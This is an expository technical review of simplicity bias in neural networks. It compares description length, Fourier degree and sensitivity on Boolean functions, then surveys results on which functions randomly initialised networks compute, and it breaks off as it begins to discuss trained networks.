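# Simplicity Biases Measured in Neural Networks: Complexity, Frequency and Sensitivity

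## Four ways to measure how simple a function is

A neural network is a program with many adjustable weights, and for each setting of those weights it computes one function from inputs to outputs. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of example inputs. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to compute, or to learn, functions that score low on some measure of complexity. Researchers study it because labelled examples alone do not determine which function a network should learn.

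Boolean functions show how many different functions can fit the same training data. A Boolean function takes a string of $n$ bits and returns a single bit. There are $2^n$ possible inputs and two possible outputs for each, so there are $2^{2^n}$ functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses them as a model system because they are small and countable, but still far too numerous for the data to determine which one produced it. With 7 bits there are 128 inputs and $2^{128}$ functions, about $3.4\times10^{38}$. If the training set contains 64 of the inputs with their labels, the other 64 outputs remain free, so $2^{64}$ functions (about $1.8\times10^{19}$) fit the labels perfectly. Exactly one of these is the function that produced the labels. The average candidate is wrong on half of the inputs outside the training set, so a learner that chose uniformly among the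 candidates would do no better there than random guessing.

Real networks often predict much better than chance, even though they can also represent functions that fit the training data but predict badly on other inputs. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, checked that a small network with 7 inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units can express almost all of the $2^{128}$ possible functions. They also cite a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which image networks memorised random labels on photographs in not much more time than they needed for the correct labels. So something other than the data must determine which of the functions that fit a network learns. The usual explanation is a bias towards simple functions, but "simple" can refer to several quantities. Most of the literature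 relies on four: description length, frequency, Fourier degree and sensitivity.

### Description length

List the outputs of a Boolean function in the numerical order of its inputs and the result is a string, the function's truth table, with 128 bits for a function of 7 bits and 2,048 for a function of 11. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. In the notation of *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026),

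$$K_U(x)=\min\{\ell(p) \mid U(p)=x\},$$

where $U$ is a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) and $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. A string that repeats "01" $n$ times has a short program however long it gets, since only the number $n$ has to grow, and writing $n$ down takes about $\log_2 n$ bits.

Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give the counting argument in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. There are fewer than $2^m$ descriptions shorter than $m$ bits, so the fraction of strings that compress by more than $k$ bits is below $2^{-k}$. Fewer than one in a thousand functions on 7 bits therefore has a program more than 10 bits shorter than its truth table, so if networks regularly produce such functions, chance is not the explanation.

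Kolmogorov complexity has two difficulties. First, it depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant. For any two universal languages, $|K_1(x)-K_2(x)|\le C$ for every string $x$, because a compiler from one language to the other has a fixed length. The constant hardly matters for long strings, but it might for short ones, such as a 128-bit truth table, and *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) cautions that $C$ can be arbitrarily large in practice. Second, no program can compute $K$. Finding the shortest program would mean running all the candidates, and some never halt. One can approach $K$ from above by finding shorter and shorter programs, but in general one can't know whether a still shorter one exists.

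Experimenters therefore substitute a compression program. Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly use Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, after a 1976 algorithm that reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, each word being the shortest stretch that has not already occurred. A repetitive string yields a few long words, a patternless one many short words. For a string $x$ of length $N$ their formula is

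$$K_{LZ}(x)=\log_2(N)\cdot\frac{N_w(x)+N_w(x^{R})}{2},$$

where $N_w$ counts the words and $x^{R}$ is the string read backwards. (A string of only zeros or only ones scores $\log_2 N$ by definition.)

The function FIRST returns the first bit of its input. On 11 bits, its truth table is 1,024 zeros followed by 1,024 ones, which splits into three words when read in either direction and scores $11\times3=33$. PARITY returns whether the number of ones is odd or even. Its table begins 0110100110010110 and never becomes periodic, but it still splits into only 21 words and scores 231, while a random table of the same length scores roughly 2,000 or more. On 7 bits, PARITY's table splits into 13 words and scores 91, not far below the raw table's 128 bits, so the proxy distinguishes less sharply among the small functions that are easiest to study.

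The LZ score also depends on the order of the inputs, although Valle Pérez and colleagues consider the effect negligible for simple orderings. And a compressor detects only certain kinds of regularity. LZ can't distinguish the digits of π from random digits, for example, even though a short program can print them.

### Frequency and Fourier degree

A function on the line can be simple in another sense, by changing slowly. On the interval from 0 to 1, one can write it as a sum of waves,

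$$f(x)=\sum_k c_k\,e^{2\pi i k x},\qquad c_k=\int_0^1 f(x)\,e^{-2\pi i k x}\,dx,$$

where the frequency $|k|$ is the number of times a wave oscillates across the interval and $|c_k|$ is its strength. A function of low frequency has nearly all its strength in waves with small $|k|$.

Bit strings have no slow and fast waves, but parities do the same job. Code each bit as $+1$ (for 0) or $-1$ (for 1), and for any set $S$ of positions let $\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$, which tells whether the bits in $S$ contain an even or odd number of ones. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, proves that every function on bit strings is a weighted sum of these parities in exactly one way:

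$$f(x)=\sum_S \hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x),\qquad \hat f(S)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(x)\,\chi_S(x)\big],$$

with the average running over all inputs. The majority vote of three bits, for instance, is $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3$. The size of $S$ plays the part of frequency, since a parity over many bits changes its value with almost any change to the input. When the outputs are also $\pm1$, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so one can treat each as the share of the function that sits at a given frequency.

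Fourier degree is the highest frequency present at all:

$$\deg(f)=\max\{|S| : \hat f(S)\neq0\}.$$

Degree is a crude measure, because a coefficient of one in a thousand counts as much as a coefficient of 1. OR, which is true when any bit is one, is the extreme case. *Further evidence towards the Fourier Entropy-Influence conjecture* (González, MacManus and Pereyra, 2026) gives its expansion, in which every non-empty set has a coefficient of $1/2^{n-1}$. On 11 bits, the parity of the whole string therefore carries only about a millionth of the total weight, yet it gives OR a degree of 11.

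Degree also depends on the arithmetic used. O'Donnell compares Fourier degree with the degree of a function's polynomial when bits are kept as 0 and 1 and added so that $1+1=0$. In that arithmetic, PARITY is $x_1+\dots+x_n$, which has degree 1, whereas OR has the full degree $n$. "Low-degree" is therefore meaningful only once the type of polynomial is specified. In work on neural networks, it nearly always refers to Fourier degree.

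### Sensitivity

Sensitivity asks how easily a small change to the input changes the output. For a Boolean function $f$ and an input $x$, it is the number of single-bit flips that alter the answer:

$$s(f,x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big],$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with its $i$-th bit flipped. Average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs of that length,

$$as_n(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}s(f,x),$$

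and runs from 0 to $n$. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, divide it by $n$ so as to compare inputs of different lengths. The normalised figure is the probability that flipping one random bit of a random input changes the output. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, leave it undivided and replace the count with $\tfrac14\sum_i|f(x)-f(x^{\oplus i})|^2$, which gives the same number when outputs are $\pm1$ and also works for a network whose output is a real number.

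Sensitivity and frequency are two views of one thing. O'Donnell derives the identity

$$as_n(f)=\sum_S |S|\,\hat f(S)^2,$$

so that average sensitivity is the average frequency of the function, each frequency counting in proportion to its weight. The vote of three bits has four squared coefficients of $\tfrac14$, three at frequency 1 and one at frequency 3, which makes $\tfrac34+\tfrac34=1.5$. Counting flips directly gives 1.5 as well. *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (2011) adds a practical reading: if noise flips each input bit independently with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the output changes with probability at most $\varepsilon\cdot as_n(f)$. With an error rate of 1% per bit, that bound is 11% for PARITY on 11 bits and 1% for FIRST.

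### Five functions on 11 bits

The research repeatedly uses four test functions, PARITY, FIRST, OR and MAJORITY, the last of which tests whether ones outnumber zeros. On 11-bit inputs, PARITY has an average sensitivity of 11 because every flip changes the answer, and FIRST has an average sensitivity of 1 because only one flip does. For MAJORITY, a given bit is decisive only when the other ten split five to five, which happens in 252 of 1,024 cases, so the average is $11\times252/1024\approx2.71$. For OR, any of the 11 flips changes the answer for the string of zeros, one flip changes it for each of the 11 strings with a single one, and no flip changes it for any other string, so the average is $22/2048\approx0.011$. For a function with random outputs, a flip changes the answer half of the time, which gives an expected average sensitivity of 5.5, with a standard deviation of only about 0.05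 because the average is over so many inputs.

| Function on 11 bits | Average sensitivity | Divided by 11 | Fourier degree | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 11 | 1 | 11 | Very short: count the ones, report odd or even |
| MAJORITY | 2.71 | 0.246 | 11 | Very short: count the ones, compare with 5.5 |
| FIRST | 1 | 0.091 | 1 | Very short: copy one bit |
| OR | 0.011 | 0.001 | 11 | Very short: look for a one |
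| Typical random function | 5.5 | 0.5 | 11 | About 2,048 bits: in effect, the whole truth table |

The degree column is not very informative, because OR has degree 11, as do about 98% of all functions. A random function has a degree below 11 only if it agrees with PARITY on exactly half of the inputs.

Average sensitivity doesn't show how sensitivity varies from input to input. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, look at the sensitivity profile, the number of inputs at each level of sensitivity. MAJORITY on 11 bits has 924 inputs of sensitivity 6, the nearly balanced ones, and 1,124 of sensitivity 0. FIRST has a lower average but no inputs of sensitivity 0. Average sensitivity also depends on input length, and for MAJORITY it grows only with the square root of the length. At 101 bits, the average is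 101 for PARITY, about 50 for a random function, about 8 for MAJORITY and 1 for FIRST.

PARITY is simple by program length but complex by average sensitivity. A one-line program computes it, yet its average sensitivity is the highest any function can have, twice that of a function chosen at random. A learner that preferred only short programs would choose PARITY over almost every other function on 11 bits, while one that preferred only low sensitivity would choose it last, so no rescaling of the measures can make their rankings agree.

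Bhattamishra and colleagues note that functions of low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, but that the converse can fail. Sparse functions, or $k$-juntas, illustrate why low sensitivity tends to go with short descriptions. They depend on only $k$ of the $n$ bits, so their average sensitivity is at most $k$, and they can be described by naming the $k$ positions and listing $2^k$ outputs. For 3 bits out of 11, this description takes about 16 bits, against 2,048 for the full table. The converse can fail because a short program's output can depend on every input bit.

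Some forms of description length give PARITY a high score. One of the alternative measures that Valle Pérez and colleagues try is the size of the smallest expression for the function written as an OR of ANDs. PARITY on 11 bits needs 1,024 ANDs in that format, each involving all 11 bits, which is the worst possible case. The invariance theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only languages that can express any program, including programs with loops and counters.

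Valle Pérez and colleagues compared their measures on functions computed by random networks and found that all of them correlate, though they differ somewhat in which regularities they pick up. They leave open which measure best captures the regularity of real-world problems. The correlation makes disagreement between measures less of a concern for the typical function in such a sample. It has no bearing on PARITY and related functions, which matter in practice because a checksum bit, for example, is a parity.

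### What random weights compute, what networks learn first, and where training ends

"Neural networks prefer simple functions" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

Simplicity bias can refer to networks before any training. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the map from a network's weights to the function it computes, $\theta\mapsto f_\theta$, the parameter-function map. Drawing the weights at random gives each function $f$ a probability $P(f)$, and this distribution is the prior over functions. The claim is that $P(f)$ is large for simple $f$. One can test it by sampling weights and counting how often each function appears, as Valle Pérez and colleagues did for LZ complexity.

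A simplicity bias can concern the order in which a network learns functions, with those early in training simpler than the later ones. Spectral bias, the tendency to fit the low-frequency parts of a target before the high-frequency parts, is an example. This kind of bias is compatible with any final function. A network trained to memorise random labels may start with a smooth function and still finish with a very irregular one.

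Or it can be a claim about the function that training finally delivers, which is what a user of the network cares about. The link to random weights runs through Bayes' rule. If $S$ is the training set,

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)},$$

and $P(S\mid f)$ is 1 when $f$ fits every label and 0 when it does not. Someone who drew random weights over and over, and kept the first draw that fitted the data, would therefore obtain each fitting function in proportion to its prior. Nobody trains networks that way. Gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error, and whether it reaches functions in similar proportions is an empirical matter.

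What a network can express is separate from all three. Hahn and Rofin stress that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can represent PARITY with suitable weights, but that those weights are very hard to find by training. A network's failure to learn a function therefore doesn't prove that it can't represent that function.

### Intended rules and shortcuts

The intended rule is the function the trainer wants the network to compute on all inputs, including those not seen in training. A shortcut is a function that agrees with the intended rule on all or most of the training inputs but differs from it elsewhere. Whether a simplicity bias helps depends on which of the two is simpler by the measure the bias follows.

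Suppose the intended rule is MAJORITY on 11 bits, and the training strings all happen to have a first bit that matches the majority. Of the 2,048 possible strings, 1,276 do. FIRST fits all of these and is wrong on the other 772. It is also less sensitive than MAJORITY and lower in both frequency and degree, and its program is, if anything, shorter. Every measure in the table that separates the two ranks FIRST as simpler. If the trainer had wanted FIRST instead, the same data and the same bias would have produced the right outcome.

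More examples of the same kind do not help. Even if a trainer supplied all 1,276 strings with correct labels, $2^{772}$ functions would still fit them. This problem is common when a network trains on easy inputs and later receives harder ones, because inputs are often easy precisely because a cruder rule also gets them right. For example, OR and PARITY give identical answers on every string with at most one 1, so high accuracy on more such strings cannot show which of the two a network has learned. The programs for the two rules are about equally short, so a preference for short descriptions gives little reason to expect one over the other, but a preference for low sensitivity strongly favors OR.

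## Which functions random networks compute

Most later work on the prior over functions builds on an experiment by Valle Pérez and colleagues, who sampled random weights for a network with 7 inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units.

### Drawing weights and counting functions

The network has a single output and about 2,000 adjustable numbers in all. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer below, passes the sum on if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU). One round of the experiment has five steps:

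1. Draw every weight independently at random, for example from a bell curve centred on zero.
2. Run the network on all 128 input strings in numerical order, with the same weights throughout.
3. Turn each output, a real number, into a bit. In the version that *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes, outputs of 0.5 or more become 1 and the rest become 0.
4. Join the 128 bits into one string, the truth table of the function that these weights compute.
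5. Compress the string to obtain its LZ complexity.

The share of rounds in which a function appears estimates its probability $P(f)$. The final plot has one point per function, with complexity on one axis and $\log P(f)$ on the other.

Counting how often each function appears is useful only if some functions repeat. If all $2^{128}$ functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10 billion samples would be about $10^{-19}$. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 10 billion weight settings from one distribution and 10 million from each of several others. The frequencies they found spanned as many orders of magnitude as samples of that size can show. Whether the weights came from a normal or a uniform distribution, and how widely they varied, made very little difference.

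When the authors ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, which also roughly describes how often words occur in a language:

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln N},\qquad N=2^{128},$$

where $r$ is the rank. Since $\ln N\approx88.7$, the most frequent function should appear in about 1.1% of the draws and the hundredth in about 0.011%. The formula has no adjustable constants. It also implies that about half of all draws land on the $2^{64}$ most frequent functions, which make up only one part in $2^{64}$ of the total.

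The authors estimate from this law that $P(f)$ varies over 39 orders of magnitude. They measured only about eight of these and extrapolated the rest, because 10 billion draws cannot reveal probabilities far below $10^{-10}$. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) give the extrapolation some support in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. They studied the perceptron, a network without hidden layers that can express far fewer functions. A power law fitted to the frequencies from a 7-input perceptron predicted that it can express 7.63 billion functions, 91% of the known number. But with 5 inputs, where they could sample every function, the rarest ones deviated from the law. So the figure of 39 is probably best treated as a rough estimate.

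Valle Pérez and colleagues plotted probability against complexity using 100 million draws. They left out functions that appeared only once, since the true probability of such a function may be far lower than one in 100 million. All the high-probability functions had low LZ complexity.

### A bound from the coding theorem

Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this pattern because of a more general result. In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied the outputs that a fixed procedure produces from random inputs. In the parameter-function map, the random inputs are the weights and the outputs are functions.

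Their starting point is the coding theorem of algorithmic information theory. Suppose a universal Turing machine reads coin flips as its program. Any particular program of $\ell$ bits then has probability $2^{-\ell}$, so the string $x$ appears with a probability of at least $2^{-K(x)}$, which is the contribution of its shortest program. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that all the longer programs for $x$ add no more than a constant factor:

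$$2^{-K(x)}\le P(x)\le 2^{-K(x)+O(1)}.$$

Here $O(1)$ stands for a constant that does not depend on $x$.

A neural network is not a universal machine. It takes a fixed number of weights and always finishes its computation. Dingle and colleagues show that the upper half of the theorem survives for such maps, with an argument that runs roughly as follows. Round the weights so that there are finitely many settings. Write a program that goes through every setting, works out which function each one gives, and tallies the results, so that it ends with a table of $P(f)$ for every $f$. Then use the table to assign code words, short ones for frequent functions and long ones for rare functions. A standard method gives a function of probability $P(f)$ a code word of about $1+\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits. Anyone who has the network's architecture can rebuild the table and look up $f$ from its code word, so the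 code word serves as a description of $f$:

$$K(f\mid\text{map})\le\log_2\frac{1}{P(f)}+O(1),\qquad\text{or}\qquad P(f)\le2^{-K(f\mid\text{map})+O(1)}.$$

For example, a function that comes up once in 1,000 draws has a code word of about 11 bits, so it must have a short description even if its truth table looks irregular.

Two more steps lead to the bound that researchers use in practice. If the map is itself easy to describe, then $K(f\mid\text{map})$ is close to $K(f)$. And since no one can compute $K(f)$, a proxy $\tilde K(f)$ such as LZ complexity takes its place:

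$$P(f)\lesssim2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the map and the proxy but not on $f$. (Dingle and colleagues write the second constant with a minus sign.) The replacement of $K$ by a compressor is an assumption, not a theorem, and they present it as one. They also estimate the constants in advance, with $b\approx0$ and

$$a\approx\frac{\log_2 N}{\max\tilde K},$$

where $N$ is the number of possible outputs. On a logarithmic plot this is a straight line that falls from a probability of 1 at zero complexity to $1/N$ at the highest complexity. The predicted slope worked well for the folding of RNA molecules, a model of the daily biological clock and a model of financial trading. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* adds protein structures and finite-state machines to the systems that show the pattern. That it turns up in such different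 places suggests that it has little to do with learning as such.

Dingle and colleagues attach five conditions to the bound. The map must be simple and nonlinear, have many more inputs than outputs, have a large number of outputs, and not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of π. For networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the map is simple because a short program can read a list of weights, fill in the architecture and evaluate it on every input. The length of that program grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$, whereas the truth table of a typical function takes $2^n$ bits. Many weight settings give the same function, there are many possible functions, and the ReLU units make the map nonlinear. They consider the condition about pseudorandom outputs the least understood of the five, and their evidence for it is that no function with both a high probability and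 a high LZ score appeared in their samples. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* treats which systems show simplicity bias as an open question.

One of the maps that Dingle and colleagues tested shows why simplicity bias requires a simple map. They multiplied random 32-bit strings by a fixed 32 × 32 matrix whose entries were randomly chosen as +1 or −1, and turned each of the 32 results into a bit according to its sign. More than half of the inputs produced under 0.1% of the outputs, yet these frequent outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. Which outputs were frequent depended on the 1,024 arbitrary matrix entries. When they built each matrix by shifting a single row along, simplicity bias returned, but only if that row was itself very simple. The random-matrix result is not a counterexample for neural networks, even though the map looks like one layer of a network, because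 the matrix is a fixed part of the map. The parameter-function map varies the weights and keeps the list of network inputs fixed, so the weights do not add to its complexity.

### Why simple functions can still be rare

The bound sets only an upper limit on a function's probability. A frequent function has a short code word and therefore a short description. But a short description may have nothing to do with how weights produce functions, and then the argument puts no lower limit on the function's probability. PARITY, for example, has a one-line program, but that program doesn't show how many weight settings would compute it.

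The bound also doesn't prove that a network has any bias. If every function had the same probability $1/N$, the bound would still hold, because it never falls much below $1/N$. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory describes what a bias must look like if there is one. Some networks have almost none. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* includes a proof that the prior becomes uniform in an extreme limit, which networks with tanh units can approach but ReLU networks probably can't.

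Dingle and colleagues expect most random draws to land close to the bound, at least on a logarithmic scale, even though a large share of the possible outputs lie far below it. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, the further an output falls below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it. Most inputs are complex, so outputs far below the bound can't have much probability together. For networks, this would mean that simple but rare functions may be numerous, but that randomly drawn weights would seldom produce any of them.

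Random networks can be biased toward simple functions and still often compute complex ones. A simple function can be far more likely than any particular complex function, but there are many more complex functions. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions and halves the probability of each, every level of complexity has the same total probability.

### How many bits must change before the output does

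The coding theorem assumes a bias and describes its form. Two groups have proved that random networks have such a bias, each using a different notion of simplicity. In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) measured simplicity by how many input bits one has to flip before the output changes.

The analysis covers ReLU networks with any number of hidden layers and weights drawn independently from a bell curve. The $n$ input bits are coded as $+1$ and $-1$, and the sign of the output is the label. The main assumption is that the hidden layers are infinitely wide. Each unit then adds up so many independent terms that the outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution (the many-variable version of the bell curve). This makes the problem manageable, because the distribution of the labels depends only on how strongly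 the outputs on each pair of inputs correlate. If two inputs differ in $h$ bits, the correlation is at least $1-2h/n$.

When $n$ is large, one flip therefore hardly moves the output. If the output has a typical size of 1, a single flip changes it by about $2/\sqrt n$ at most. If successive flips acted independently, $h$ of them would change it by about $2\sqrt{h/n}$, which reaches 1 at $h=n/4$. That is a heuristic estimate. What De Palma and colleagues prove is that the average number of random flips needed to change the label grows at least in proportion to $n$, and their simulations put it at about $n/3$. Someone who picks the bits to flip needs far fewer. For large $n$, the nearest string with a different label is at an average distance of at least

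$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi\ln n}}.$$

With 1,000 bits this comes to nearly 5 well-chosen flips, against roughly 330 random ones. For a function drawn uniformly from all Boolean functions, the averages are 1 and 2, whatever the length. (Other activation functions give the same rates of growth, but the factor in front can be much smaller.)

For PARITY both numbers are 1. De Palma and colleagues conclude that a random network computes PARITY with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $n$, although they state this in a remark and not as a separate theorem. If they are right, a function can have a short program and still be improbable, and low sensitivity is the better guide to what random networks compute. For FIRST, random flips take $(n+1)/2$ attempts on average to hit the one bit that matters, but the nearest differently labelled string is always one flip away. So FIRST isn't typical of random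 networks either, despite its low score on every measure. MAJORITY is closer to typical because its nearest differently labelled string is about $0.4\sqrt n$ flips away on average.

Individual inputs vary a lot around these averages. De Palma and colleagues searched exhaustively around random strings, using a new random network each time. They found a single-bit flip that changed the label for 45% of 50-bit strings, 38% of 100-bit strings and 29% of 150-bit strings. For a uniformly drawn function of 50 bits, practically every string has a single-bit flip that changes its label.

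Their correlation formula also yields a bound on average sensitivity, which makes the result easier to compare with other work. Two Gaussian outputs with correlation $\rho$ have opposite signs with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, so for infinitely wide ReLU networks

$$\mathbb{E}\big[as_n(f)\big]\le\frac{n}{\pi}\arccos\!\Big(1-\frac2n\Big)\approx\frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt n.$$

At 101 bits the limit is 6.4, which is below even MAJORITY's average of about 8.

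De Palma and colleagues also checked whether the property survives training. They trained 400 networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits in images of 784 black or white pixels, and the networks reached 98.8% accuracy on new images. For random pixel patterns, the distance to the nearest differently labelled pattern stayed close to 4.33, the theoretical value for untrained networks. For test images, the distance averaged about 10.5 when the network had classified the image correctly and 2.3 when it had not. They note that the property can't survive training on every task, since a network that has learned to copy one input bit is always one flip away from a different answer.

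### How many inputs receive the label 1

Mingard and colleagues counted the number $t$ of the $2^n$ inputs that a random function labels 1. A uniformly drawn function on 7 bits almost always has $t$ near 64. They proved that for a perceptron with random weights, every value of $t$ from 0 to $2^n-1$ is equally likely, with probability $2^{-n}$. They assumed that the inputs are coded 0 and 1, that the perceptron has no bias term and outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, and that changing the sign of any weight doesn't change its probability.

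The proof draws the weights in two stages, sizes first and signs second. Take two inputs and weights of size 1 and 2. There are four ways to choose the signs:

| Weights | Inputs labelled 1 | $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −2 | none | 0 |
| +1, −2 | 10 | 1 |
| −1, +2 | 01, 11 | 2 |
| +1, +2 | 10, 01, 11 | 3 |

Each choice of signs gives a different $t$, and all four choices are equally likely. The paper shows that the same is true for any number of inputs and practically any set of sizes, so $t$ is uniform.

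With 7 inputs, such a perceptron has a 13 in 128 chance of outputting 1 on fewer than a tenth of the strings. For a uniformly drawn function, the chance is less than one in $10^{21}$. Functions with very small or very large $t$ have low entropy, meaning that one label is much more common than the other. Few functions have such values of $t$, so each gets a large share of the probability. These functions are also simple in that they have short formulas, because a function that is true on only $t$ inputs can be defined by listing those inputs.

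A perceptron computes OR, which outputs 1 on everything except the string of zeros, if all its weights are positive. With 7 inputs, this happens in exactly one random draw out of 128. The perceptron copies the last bit only if the last weight is positive, the others are negative and the last outweighs the others combined. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, this happens once in $128\times7!$ draws, or about once in 645,000. A perceptron can't compute PARITY at all, but larger networks can. OR and PARITY agree on strings with at most one 1. If PARITY is as improbable as De Palma and colleagues infer, random draws that fit the labels of those strings would compute OR far more often than PARITY, even if the trainer wanted PARITY.

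Adding a random constant (a threshold term) to the perceptron's weighted sum generally strengthens the bias towards unequal numbers of 0s and 1s. If the constant varies widely enough, it outweighs the inputs, and the perceptron gives every input the same label, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For deeper networks, Mingard and colleagues proved, again in the limit of infinite width, that an extra ReLU layer never raises the expected entropy and usually lowers it. Without threshold terms, this holds for any set of inputs. With them, it holds only if they vary widely enough or the network has enough layers. The entropy tends to fall because each ReLU layer makes the network's responses to different inputs more alike.

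Valle Pérez and colleagues saw something similar in their samples, where LZ complexity shifted downwards as the number of hidden layers increased from two to five and eight. Increasing it from zero to two produced more complex functions, most likely because the perceptron, which has no hidden layers, could not express them.

### Does the order of the inputs matter?

At 7 bits, the LZ score of a function that copies a single input bit depends on which bit it copies. With the rows in numerical order, the tables for the first and last bits each split into 3 words and score 21, while the tables for the five bits in between split into 4 words and score 28. The input bits are interchangeable in a random network, so all seven functions have exactly the same probability, and their scores differ only because of the row order. This difference is small compared with PARITY's score of 91, but shuffling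 the rows would distort the scores much more.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also showed that the pattern does not depend on LZ. Probability still fell with complexity when they used three measures that ignore the order of the inputs: the size of a compact logical formula for the function, the fraction of inputs whose label changes under at least one single-bit flip, and a score that averages the effect of flipping one bit and of flipping two.

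This answers the worry about ordering but makes the result harder to interpret, because two of the three alternatives are forms of sensitivity and all the measures correlate across the sampled functions. The data fit a bias towards insensitive functions about as well as a bias towards short descriptions. LZ also misses some of the structure in what random networks compute. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on functions generated by networks with random weights, the trained networks predicted unseen labels better than guessing, even for functions with the maximum LZ score. They did no better than guessing on truly random functions.

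### Is it only a preference for near-constant functions?

A truth table with very few ones compresses well, so a bias towards unequal labels would by itself produce a link between probability and LZ complexity. Evidence from Mingard and colleagues partly supports this explanation. They found that perceptrons with Gaussian weights and with uniform weights have almost identical curves of probability against rank, and they suggest that the bias towards low entropy mainly determines the shape of this Zipf curve. The curve on its own may therefore provide little information about any other kind of simplicity.

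Functions with the same $t$ are not equally likely, however, so label balance is not the only source of bias. Among the functions with exactly 64 ones that a 7-input perceptron computes, the seven most frequent each copy a single input bit. The most frequent functions with 64 ones are also more probable than the most frequent ones with 47, even though those with 64 have more balanced labels. For 5 inputs, Mingard and colleagues calculated that copying the last bit is about 3 times as likely as the average function with equally balanced labels if the weights are uniform, and about 10 times as likely if they follow a bell curve. The strength of this further bias therefore depends on how the weights are drawn, whereas the theorem about $t$ does not.

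The two effects can be separated in a perceptron that has no threshold term and whose inputs are coded $-1$ and $+1$. It always gives opposite labels to an input and the same input with every sign flipped, so exactly half of the inputs receive the label 1. This removes the bias towards unequal labels, and Mingard and colleagues describe it as the only exception to that bias they found. In a 5-input version, they still saw a clear link between probability and LZ complexity. The sensitivity formula also applies here and is exact for normally distributed weights. With 11 inputs, the average sensitivity is 2.1, compared with about 5.5 for a typical function with balanced labels.

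Valle Pérez and colleagues trained small networks on target functions whose outputs were half zeros and half ones. They trained the networks on samples of 64 of the 128 inputs and measured their errors on all 128. Even with the outputs balanced, the errors varied considerably and were larger for targets with higher LZ complexity.

For a trained network, the bias among functions with similar $t$ is arguably more important. If about half of the training labels are 1, no near-constant function fits them, so by Bayes' rule all such functions have zero posterior probability, however high their prior probability. The remaining functions have fairly balanced labels.

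### From 7 bits to larger networks

The counting experiment works only because the network is tiny, but Valle Pérez and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the same result from larger networks. In the coding-theorem bound, a function's probability depends mainly on the function itself, and the network affects only $a$ and $b$. Once a network can express every function, adding weights should therefore change the probabilities little. Dingle and colleagues' RNA results also suggest that small systems tend to obscure simplicity bias rather than create it, since the effect was much less clear for molecules of around 10 letters than for those of 55.

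They also tested a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images. They gave it 1,000 photographs and recorded how it divided them into two classes under 250 random settings of its weights. With $2^{1000}$ possible labellings, they could not estimate probabilities by counting repeats, so they calculated them from the Gaussian approximation for infinitely wide networks. Labellings with lower probability were more complex, measured as the share of images close to an input with a different label.

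This is weaker evidence than the 7-bit count because it covers the network's behaviour on only 1,000 images and uses a measure related to sensitivity, not description length. The probabilities are also approximate. The Gaussian approximation agreed very well with direct counts for a fully connected network on 10 images of digits, but 10 images allow only 1,024 labellings. On 1,000 inputs, two ways of computing the approximation gave logarithms of the probability that differed by up to about 10%. For a labelling with probability $2^{-1000}$, a 10% difference in the logarithm changes the probability by a factor of about $10^{30}$. The calculation can still rank labellings whose probabilities differ by much more than that, but the individual values are not reliable.

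The theorem about the nearest differently labelled string, by contrast, applies to long inputs. At 7 bits its formula gives a distance of 0.76, which is uninformative because any two different strings are at least one flip apart. Simulations matched the formula from about 100 bits upwards. The bound on average sensitivity is useful for both short and long inputs. At 7 bits it is at most 1.7 for infinitely wide ReLU networks, about half the value of 3.5 for a uniformly drawn function, and the gap widens as the inputs get longer. All of these results concern networks that process their whole input in one pass through successive layers of weighted sums. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues have since sampled random transformers and measured their sensitivity.

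## Whether trained networks follow the same bias

The bias of random networks matters in practice only if it persists after training. Networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each adjustment to the network's weights from a small batch of examples.

### What random sampling would predict

By Bayes' rule, random sampling would yield the functions that fit the training labels in proportion to their priors. For any two such functions,

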